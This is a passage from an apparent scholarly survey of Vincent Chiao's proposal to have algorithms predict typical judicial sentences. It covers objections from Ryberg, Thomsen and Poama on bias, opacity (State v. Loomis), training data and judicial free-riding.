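Brennan-Marquez and Chiao (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends*, accept that people disagree like this, and argue that the disagreement is a reason to use machines. If a court's judges are divided between 12 and 36 months, the burglar can't know what sentence he faces until he knows who the judge is, and most defendants don't appear in court often enough for the luck to even out. A program that combines the different views would at least make his sentence predictable. Criminal sentencing is their main example.

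This argument is better than the appeal to common ground because it doesn't need judges to agree about anything. But it is an argument for predictability, which can be achieved in other ways. A legislature could decide whether a long record makes a burglary worse, which would give judges a reason for their sentences. A judge who moves to 24 months to match the average can't give the burglar that kind of reason.

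Chiao later came to think that proportionality explains little. In *Proportionality and Its Discontents* (2022), he argues that the word is a conventional way of presenting judgments about whether a punishment fits a crime, and that a system is proportionate to the degree that it fits widely shared norms. This view partly supports the case for the algorithm, because if proportionality is a matter of convention, a survey of what judges do comes close to measuring it, provided that judges share everyone else's norms. But it also makes proportionality less important. Chiao still thinks there can be good reasons to keep punishment in line with shared norms, but they are ordinary reasons that someone would have to state and defend.

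### Bias in past sentences

Probably the most familiar objection to algorithms in criminal justice is that a program trained on biased sentences will make biased predictions. This objection is especially serious for an algorithm whose whole purpose is to imitate judges.

Chiao's general reply is that judges are already biased, so the question is whether the program would make things better or worse. He cites research finding that judges have the same kinds of unconscious racial bias as other people. He also cites *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015), which studied sentencing after the federal guidelines became advisory in 2005. The gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew by two months, about 4 percent of the average sentence. It was larger among judges appointed after the change than among those who had worked under the binding rules.

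This seems to show that structure restrains bias, but Starr and Rehavi's *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) found no evidence that racial disparity had increased after the Supreme Court's decision. They followed cases from arrest to sentence to include changes in charging and plea bargaining, and tried to separate the decision's effect from existing trends. They did find persistent racial disparity that they couldn't explain.

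Even if Yang is right, the finding gives Chiao mixed support. The binding guidelines held the gap down, but he wanted advisory predictions, which are closer to the system under which the gap grew. But Yang suggests that the older judges had got used to the guidelines and kept some of the habit when they no longer had to follow them. An advisory prediction might create a similar habit.

It matters a good deal whether judges share a bias or differ in it, because the algorithm should reduce disparities between judges. Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, studied over 500,000 federal defendants and found that the gap in sentence length between Black and other defendants was three months wider under judges appointed by Republican presidents. Some of the bias is therefore a disparity between judges.

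Whether it would do so depends on the program's data. Suppose that five of ten judges give every burglar 24 months, and the other five give 24 to white burglars and 30 to Black ones (invented figures again). The average gap is three months. If the data include each offender's race, or something like an address from which race can be inferred, the program will predict 24 months for a white burglar and 27 for a Black one. If every judge then moves halfway to the prediction, the gap among the biased judges falls from six months to four and a half, but the gap among the fair judges rises from zero to one and a half. The average gap is still three months.

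Suppose the program can't distinguish between the two groups, which are equal in size. It predicts 25.5 months for everyone. The biased judges' gap falls to three months and the fair judges still have none, so the average gap is halved. A program that is really blind to race could therefore reduce the disparity even though it learned from biased sentences. Such a program is hard to build because so many facts correlate with race. Economists who studied bail in New York City estimated that a sophisticated model discriminated against Black defendants even though its training data did not include race.

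In Canada, blindness would also be unlawful in some cases. The Criminal Code requires judges to pay particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders and to consider alternatives to prison. In *R v Gladue* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges must take account of the systemic disadvantages that bring so many Indigenous people before the courts. In *R v Ipeelee* (2012), it found that the overrepresentation of Indigenous people in prison had worsened since then and that some courts had misapplied *Gladue*, for instance by asking offenders to prove that their background had caused the crime.

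Chiao cites both judgments, and they are a hard test for his proposal. The developers could add facts about an offender's background to the data, such as a childhood in foster care. But the program would give those facts the weight that judges had given them, and in 2012 the country's highest court said that many judges had been weighing them wrongly. A program trained on those judges' sentences would have passed the mistake on to every judge who used it.

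Chiao's most encouraging evidence comes from bail. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss court if released. The predictions were hard to check because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. The researchers relied on differences between judges, some of whom release more people than others although they hear similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the program to pick the riskiest to jail, until it had picked as many as a stricter judge would have jailed. Since all of these defendants had in fact been released, the researchers could see who had missed court and whether the program had chosen better than the stricter judges.

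Compared with judges' decisions on New York bail, a prediction program could reduce missed court dates by an estimated 25 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by about 42 percent without more missed court dates. The program still did better than the judges when the racial make-up of the people it jailed had to match that of the people arrested. In later research on New York bail, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

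These results don't carry over to sentencing as Chiao conceives it. The bail program could beat the judges because whether a defendant came to court didn't depend on any judge's opinion. If judges overestimated the risk from Black defendants, the data could reveal the error. Chiao's program has no such check, so if every judge gives Black burglars six months too many, a program that predicts the extra six months counts as perfectly accurate.

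The same difficulty affects many tests of fairness. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, describes the best-known dispute, over a risk assessment tool called COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica found that among people in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as high risk. The tool's maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both measures require a record of who reoffended, and a predicted sentence has no equivalent. Huq would judge such tools by the net burden they place on a racial minority. That test could at least be applied to Chiao's algorithm, because months in prison can be counted.

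In 2019 Chiao proposed asking whether each stage of the criminal process adds to the racial disparity from the stage before. A court could apply that test to a sentencing algorithm, and developers could adjust its predictions until they added no disparity. But the developers would then have to decide which differences between sentences were justified, and the predictions would no longer simply reflect what judges think.

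### Opacity and due process

Eric Loomis was charged over a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin in 2013. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge referred to his COMPAS score and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Nobody in court could see how COMPAS had calculated the score, because the company that made it treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis appealed, arguing that this denied him due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty.

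The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score and that the judge remained free to disagree with it. But it also ruled that judges may not use risk scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence. It required reports containing the scores to carry five warnings, including that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups and cannot identify high-risk individuals.

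The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the warnings would do little. They don't indicate how much to discount a score, and most judges can't work that out for themselves. People also tend to stay close to a number they have seen, even if they know it is unreliable, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Chiao, however, wants the number to influence the length of the sentence, because disparity would stay the same if judges ignored it. Anchoring therefore helps his proposal unless the prediction is poor, in which case it does harm.

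Much of the opacity in *Loomis* came from commercial secrecy. Huq describes COMPAS as a fairly straightforward formula, so the company could have fixed this by publishing it. Chiao was uneasy about private developers, and in 2019 he called for the state to build such tools or set up a body to regulate them.

Some programs are so complex that publishing them wouldn't help, because even experts can't say why they give a particular answer. Chiao admitted that there is something unsettling about this, but he compared such programs with human judges. A judge can explain a sentence, but psychologists have found large gaps between the reasons people give for their decisions and the actual causes. A judge who cites the victim's distress may have been influenced by the defendant's appearance without knowing it. Chiao returned to the comparison in a 2021 chapter on whether human judges are more transparent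 than algorithms. People may overrate how well they understand one another. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this mistake is why people demand explanations for algorithms' decisions when judges and doctors often don't explain their own.

The reply shows that judges' reasons are poor evidence of what caused a sentence, but reasons also give a defendant something to challenge. If a judge gives a burglar 38 months because he targeted an elderly widow, his lawyer can argue on appeal that the victim was neither elderly nor a widow, or that this doesn't justify an extra fourteen months. That argument doesn't depend on whether the judge was secretly in a bad mood. A bare prediction of 38 months gives the lawyer no reasons to dispute. Ryberg complains in *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* (2022) that people who worry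 about opaque algorithms seldom say exactly what the problem is, and this lack of reasons to challenge seems to be a large part of it.

Chiao's proposal largely answers this objection because the judge still has to give reasons for the sentence. That answer would fail if judges began to justify a 24-month sentence by writing that the program predicted 24 months.

On due process, Chiao argued in 2019 that defendants should be able to correct the facts that go into a program but have no right to challenge its design. He pointed out that a defendant can't demand that a judge weigh the evidence by a particular method, and that criminal courts are bad places to argue about statistics. He would leave those arguments to a specialist regulator. This is sensible for most technical questions, but some design choices have obvious consequences for the person being sentenced. In the earlier burglary example,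 one extremely harsh judge raised the mean sentence to 34 months and left the median at 24. A burglar whose judge has just seen the figure 34 has a strong interest in knowing that the program predicts the mean, and in being allowed to argue that it should predict the median.

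## How later writers judged the proposal

Most later writers who mention *Predicting Proportionality* cite it in passing, as one of several defences of sentencing algorithms. The detailed critique is Ryberg's *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, published online in 2021 and in print in 2023. Ryberg assumes for the sake of argument that the program would make sentences for similar crimes more alike, as Chiao expects, and asks whether that would improve sentencing.

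### Less disparity around the wrong sentence

Judges who use the program will converge on the present average sentence. The usual objection to disparity rests on the retributivist principle of proportionality, but many retributivists think present sentences are much too severe. If they are right, the average sentence is unjust, and Ryberg sees no obvious reason to prefer a narrow spread around it to a wide one.

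Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, relies mainly on Andreas von Hirsch, who helped to build the modern theory of proportionality and held that even the most serious crimes should seldom bring more than five years in prison. Ryberg also cites people who care more about preventing crime than about desert, such as the criminologist Michael Tonry, who concluded from the research on deterrence that courts should send few offenders to prison, and for shorter times. Many judges and voters would disagree with these views, but the argument requires only that the average sentence be wrong, and it would apply equally to a system that was too lenient.

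The ten burglary judges, whose sentences run from 10 to 38 months, show how it works. Suppose that the burglar deserves 12 months (another invented figure). Without the program, the judges miss the just sentence by 12.4 months on average. If each moves halfway to the prediction of 24 months, the range of sentences halves, but the average error only falls to 12.0 months. Two burglars are clearly worse off, because their sentences rise from 10 and 14 months, both close to what they deserved, to 17 and 19.

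The average barely moves because nearly all the sentences are too long. Every month the program adds to a lenient sentence cancels a month it takes off a harsh one. The small improvement comes from the one judge who had been too lenient.

This calculation treats every undeserved month as equally bad. If large errors are disproportionately bad, the program does help. One simple way to model this is to square the errors, so that a sentence 20 months too long counts four times as much as one 10 months too long. The average squared error then falls by about a quarter, from 213.6 to 161.4. By this measure, moving sentences toward their average helps whatever the just sentence is, as long as the average itself stays the same.

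Much depends on whether the assumption is reasonable. Ryberg rejects it in a footnote because he finds it hard to see how anyone could support it or work out the details, and because nobody, to his knowledge, had ever defended it. But Thomsen's *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020), a chapter in a book that Ryberg co-edited, reports that in many theories of sentencing the seriousness of an error isn't simply proportional to its size, and over-punishment counts much more heavily than leniency. Thomsen cites 2013 work by the political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström.

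The assumption also has some intuitive support. If a court had to hand out ten undeserved months, most of us would rather it gave ten burglars one month each than gave one burglar all ten. Nobody can say exactly how much worse the second outcome is, but that is no reason to think the two are equally bad. Ryberg's own comparison also requires assuming that the twenty-sixth undeserved month is no worse than the first.

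A critic could instead judge the program by whether an offender gets an acceptable sentence at all. If 12 months is the most a burglar may receive, one judge in ten respects the limit without the program and none does with it, so by that standard the program makes things worse. Ryberg doesn't go that far. He says explicitly that his argument doesn't imply that reducing disparity is always wrong.

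Even if large errors count for more, the general level of sentences can matter more than the spread. Suppose the ten judges ignored the program and each took four months off their original sentence. The range would still be 28 months, but the average error would fall to 9.6 months and the average squared error to 133.6, both lower than with the program. A court could both shorten sentences and use the program, but a program trained on old sentences would pull judges back toward the old level.

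### Fairness between offenders and public confidence

A natural defence of Chiao is that relative proportionality has value in itself, even when every sentence is too long. Ryberg replies that anyone who says this must explain how relative and absolute proportionality relate. He finds problems with each of the three possible answers.

If relative proportionality always comes first, a court that has given one petty thief 20 years must give the next one 20 years as well, even if both deserve two months' probation. If absolute proportionality always comes first, equal treatment can still break ties, but the tiniest improvement in the average sentence would justify any amount of disparity. Ryberg thinks the third option, weighing the two against each other, is the most appealing, but says that nobody has worked out how to do it.

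This is a gap in the theory, but Chiao may not need to fill it. We need to know how to weigh two values only when we have to give up some of one to get more of the other. In the burglary example, the program halves the range of sentences and slightly reduces their average distance from the just sentence, so it does at least as well on both counts. Ryberg's hard case is a reform that lowers sentences a little and increases disparity a lot, which is not what Chiao proposed. Ryberg's objection has more force when a government must choose between the program and an alternative such as the four-month cut. The cut gets sentences closer to what burglars deserve, but the program treats burglars more alike, and it is hard to say which is better without a theory of how to weigh the two.

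Chiao could also avoid retributivism, since he meant the argument of *Predicting Proportionality* to work even for people who are unsure what punishment is for. For example, a burglar can object that his sentence depended on which judge he happened to get without having any view about what burglars deserve.

The other defence Ryberg considers is that disparity has bad consequences, because people may lose respect for the courts if they see similar offenders treated differently. He answers that this is an empirical claim and may be false where the disparity has no visible pattern. The public will notice if judges treat a minority more harshly, but it may not notice random variation between judges. He adds that unequal sentences can have good consequences, since two offenders who are equally to blame may differ in how dangerous they are or in how prison would affect them.

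His point about what the public notices is fair, although defence lawyers who appear before the same judges every week presumably notice a lot. His point about dangerousness is weaker. It gives a judge a reason to treat a dangerous burglar differently from a harmless one, but disparity between judges depends on who hears the case, and the harsh judge is as likely to get the harmless burglar.

### What the program should learn from

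Ryberg sums up his critique as a dilemma about training data. Developers can train the program either on the sentences that judges have actually given or on those they ought to have given. The first option is practical but reproduces whatever is wrong with the existing sentences. The second requires judges to work out the just sentence in a large number of old cases, which assumes that somebody has already settled how severely each crime deserves to be punished. If the results were far below current sentences, Ryberg thinks that no legal system would accept a program that overturned its sentencing practice overnight. *Feasibility of Applying Algorithmic Criminal Justice in the Sentencing phase*, a Persian-language article, builds on Ryberg's work to examine whether courts could use such tools in penal systems that are far from ideal.

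Developers could also take a middle course, training the program on real sentences but having it predict the sentence that seven judges in ten would exceed. In the burglary example that is 18 months, which one of the judges already gives, so it would not be a radical change. If every judge moved halfway toward it, their sentences would run from 14 to 28 months. The range would be halved, as before, and the average miss would fall from 12.4 months to 9.0.

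The drawback is that the program would no longer just report what most judges do, which is much of its appeal to them. Somebody would have to decide that current sentences are too long, and a different government could use the same setting to predict 30 months.

Thomsen defends fully automated sentencing, in which the program's output is ordinarily the sentence, though judges would still have to establish, for instance, whether mitigating circumstances were present. He is much more enthusiastic about computers in court than Ryberg, but just as opposed to learning from past sentences. Although he mentions Chiao's 2018 article only in a list of contributions to the debate, this objection applies to it directly.

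Thomsen argues that machine learning works well when we know the right answer in many past cases and want to predict it in new ones. We can train a program to forecast rain because we know on which days it rained. But we don't know which past sentences were just, and Thomsen thinks that most or all of them may have been too harsh, so training on them would be "practically pointless". Court records do contain what Chiao's program would predict, but by Thomsen's argument that is the wrong thing to predict.

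He would rather have people write the program from a theory of just sentencing. Since theorists disagree, he suggests combining their theories and weighting each by how likely it is to be true. In his example, theories with probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 percent recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison, and the weighted average is about 101 days. A proper version would also account for how bad it would be, under each theory, for a sentence to be too long or too short, which could change the answer a lot.

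Like Chiao's approach, Thomsen's can produce a sentence that none of the combined views recommends, though Thomsen would combine theories of punishment rather than the opinions of judges. He argues that a judge who is unsure which theory is true should avoid a sentence that would be horrendous if the less likely theory turned out to be right. But his version needs theories that give a number of days for each crime, and he admits that building it would take "herculean efforts".

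Thomsen ultimately doubts that we should try algorithmic sentencing. Politicians in many countries win votes by promising harsher punishment, which criminologists call penal populism, and judges soften the effect by using their discretion. A government under that pressure would commission a harsh program, and judges could no longer moderate it.

That is a serious problem for Thomsen's own design and a smaller one for Chiao's. A minister who wants longer sentences can quickly change a weight in a hand-written program. To change the predictions of a program that learns from judges, the minister would have to change what judges do or tamper with the data. Chiao's program would also learn the leniency that judges now use to soften harsh laws, at least where the law allows it.

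### Recognising an improvement

In his 2021 chapter on transparency, Chiao again argued that we should compare algorithms with the judges we have now rather than with perfect justice. Van Wingerden and Plesničar reply to him in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book. They agree that a small improvement on current practice is worth having, but argue that we can't know whether a change is an improvement unless we know what ideal we are trying to approach. They then compare judges and computers by how legitimate their decisions are.

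They are partly right. When the program moves a judge from 38 months to 31, the new sentence is closer to the just one if the burglar deserves less than 34.5 months. When it moves another judge from 10 to 17, the new sentence is closer only if the burglar deserves more than 13.5. To approve of both changes, then, we need to believe that the just sentence is between 13.5 and 34.5 months. That belief requires much less than a complete theory of punishment, but we can't derive it from a comparison with current practice.

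In *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg looks for a general test of whether one sentencing algorithm is better than another. He cites Chiao once, as a defender of such tools. The simplest test is how closely the algorithm matches human judges, and Chiao's program would do very well on it. Ryberg rejects this test because judges make mistakes. Similarly, a program that copied radiologists' errors would disappoint hospitals, which want programs to find the tumours that radiologists miss.

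A better test is how closely the recommendations match the best theory of punishment, but theorists disagree about which theory that is, and none is precise enough to determine whether a thief should get four months or five. Ryberg then proposes a rougher test, that the more lenient algorithm is better, because present sentences are generally too long. This works when one algorithm is more lenient in every case. But suppose one program gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, another gives them 4, 3 and 9, and all these sentences are too long. The first program gives two of the offenders shorter sentences, while the second imposes one month less in total. Ryberg knows of no retributivist theory that settles which is better. The test also fails once sentences are no longer too long, because it would still favour the more lenient program, even one that only fined murderers.

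The philosopher Thomas Douglas replied with a way to compare sentencing algorithms, which Ryberg (2024) quotes and discusses in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*. Douglas would ask experts with different views of punishment for the best sentence in each of a range of cases, and use the mean or median of their answers as the target for that case. The better algorithm would be the one whose sentences are closer to the targets overall. Douglas offered this as a rule of thumb that he thought very likely to identify the better algorithm.

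Ryberg likes the idea but gives three reasons for doubt. Experts disagree about what kind of punishment to use, and prison and community service cannot be averaged. Their theories are often too undeveloped to yield a number. And if one expert says one year and another says three, both will regard the average of two years as wrong.

The last objection reintroduces the assumption from Ryberg's footnote. Suppose one of the two experts is right and we have no idea which. If we follow one of them at random, we will be exactly right half the time and two years out the other half, so the average error is one year. If we choose a two-year sentence, we will always be one year out. The two policies are equally good if a two-year error is exactly twice as bad as a one-year error, but the compromise is better if it is more than twice as bad.

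Douglas's method could also help Chiao. If a varied panel of experts put the sentence for the burglary at about 12 months and the program predicted 24, the developers would at least have a warning before they gave the prediction to judges.

Ryberg takes the question further in "Punishment and Artificial Intelligence" (2025), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Punishment*. He considers whether an algorithm that seemed very good at choosing sentences should replace human judges, and concludes that the ethics of punishment offers little basis for deciding. He fears that governments may decide on arbitrary grounds before anyone has done the necessary work. Chiao never proposed replacing judges, but much the same problem arises in determining whether an algorithm's advice has improved their sentences.

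### Judges who rely on each other

Andrei Poama, in *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, raises a different objection to Chiao's proposal and to similar ones by Leibovitch and by Laqueur and Copus. The objection starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, which gives a reason to think that the typical sentence is a good guide. According to the theorem, if people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if eleven judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time.

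A judge who knows this has a good reason to follow the majority, but doing so adds no new opinion to the data. Poama calls this epistemic free-riding, because each judge benefits from the thinking of others without contributing any. If every judge does it, their opinions lose the independence that the theorem requires. This behaviour is reasonable for each judge, so it is harder to train away than laziness or blind faith in computers. In the *SAILS Lunch Time Seminar* (2024) at Leiden University, Poama examined three institutional remedies and concluded that none was both feasible and desirable.

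Having judges write a provisional sentence before they see the prediction would help only if they thought carefully about it. A busy judge who expects to see the majority view a minute later has little reason to do so.

The theorem also assumes that judges are more often right than wrong, which Ryberg and Thomsen doubt. If the eleven judges were each right only 40 percent of the time, because they shared a habit of punishing too much, the majority would be right only about 25 percent of the time. Pooling their opinions would then make errors more likely, even if every judge thought independently.

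### Chiao's later work

None of the titles on Chiao's publication list is a reply to Ryberg. The notes to *Proportionality and Its Discontents* cite Ryberg's earlier writing on proportionality several times, but not the 2018 article or Ryberg's critique of it. Still, the 2018 article partly answers the critique.

Ryberg's argument assumes that a just sentence exists independently of what courts do. If proportionality is a matter of shared norms, as Chiao came to think, nobody can show by reasoning alone that a burglar deserves 12 months. Chiao makes this point in response to von Hirsch, who had argued that very harsh sentences can't express blame properly because their harshness obscures the message. What seems draconian to von Hirsch may seem to someone else a conventional way of expressing blame, Chiao replies, and pure reasoning can't settle the disagreement.

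He also observes in a note that official bodies often start from existing practice. English law requires those who write sentencing guidelines to consider the sentences courts already give, and the American federal guidelines were meant to systematise past sentences, although scholars dispute how far they did. Ryberg's objection would therefore count against many ordinary guidelines as well as Chiao's program. That doesn't refute the objection, but it means that it is less about computers than about any reform that starts from current sentences.

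A drawback of Chiao's answer is that he can't use proportionality to condemn a whole society that agrees on savage punishments. He would have to appeal to something else, such as the suffering prison causes or how little crime it prevents, and a program that predicts what judges consider proportionate contains no information about either.

In *Unreasonably hypothetical*, a November talk at Queen's University, Chiao (2025) argued that abstract principles can't produce a single correct sentence and that judges in a common law system reason by comparing cases. This fits the 2018 proposal well, because the program compares cases. But he was criticizing the Supreme Court of Canada, which strikes down mandatory minimum sentences by imagining offenders for whom they would be too harsh. He complained that the Court was replacing democratic accountability with judicial intuition. The 2018 program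 would give judges' intuitions more influence over one another, though only within the limits the legislature has set.

Ryberg's objection also applies when it is unclear exactly which sentence is right. Suppose reasonable people could defend anything from 6 to 18 months for the burglary. Three of the ten judges give a sentence in that range without the program, and only one does after they have all moved their sentences halfway to 24 months.
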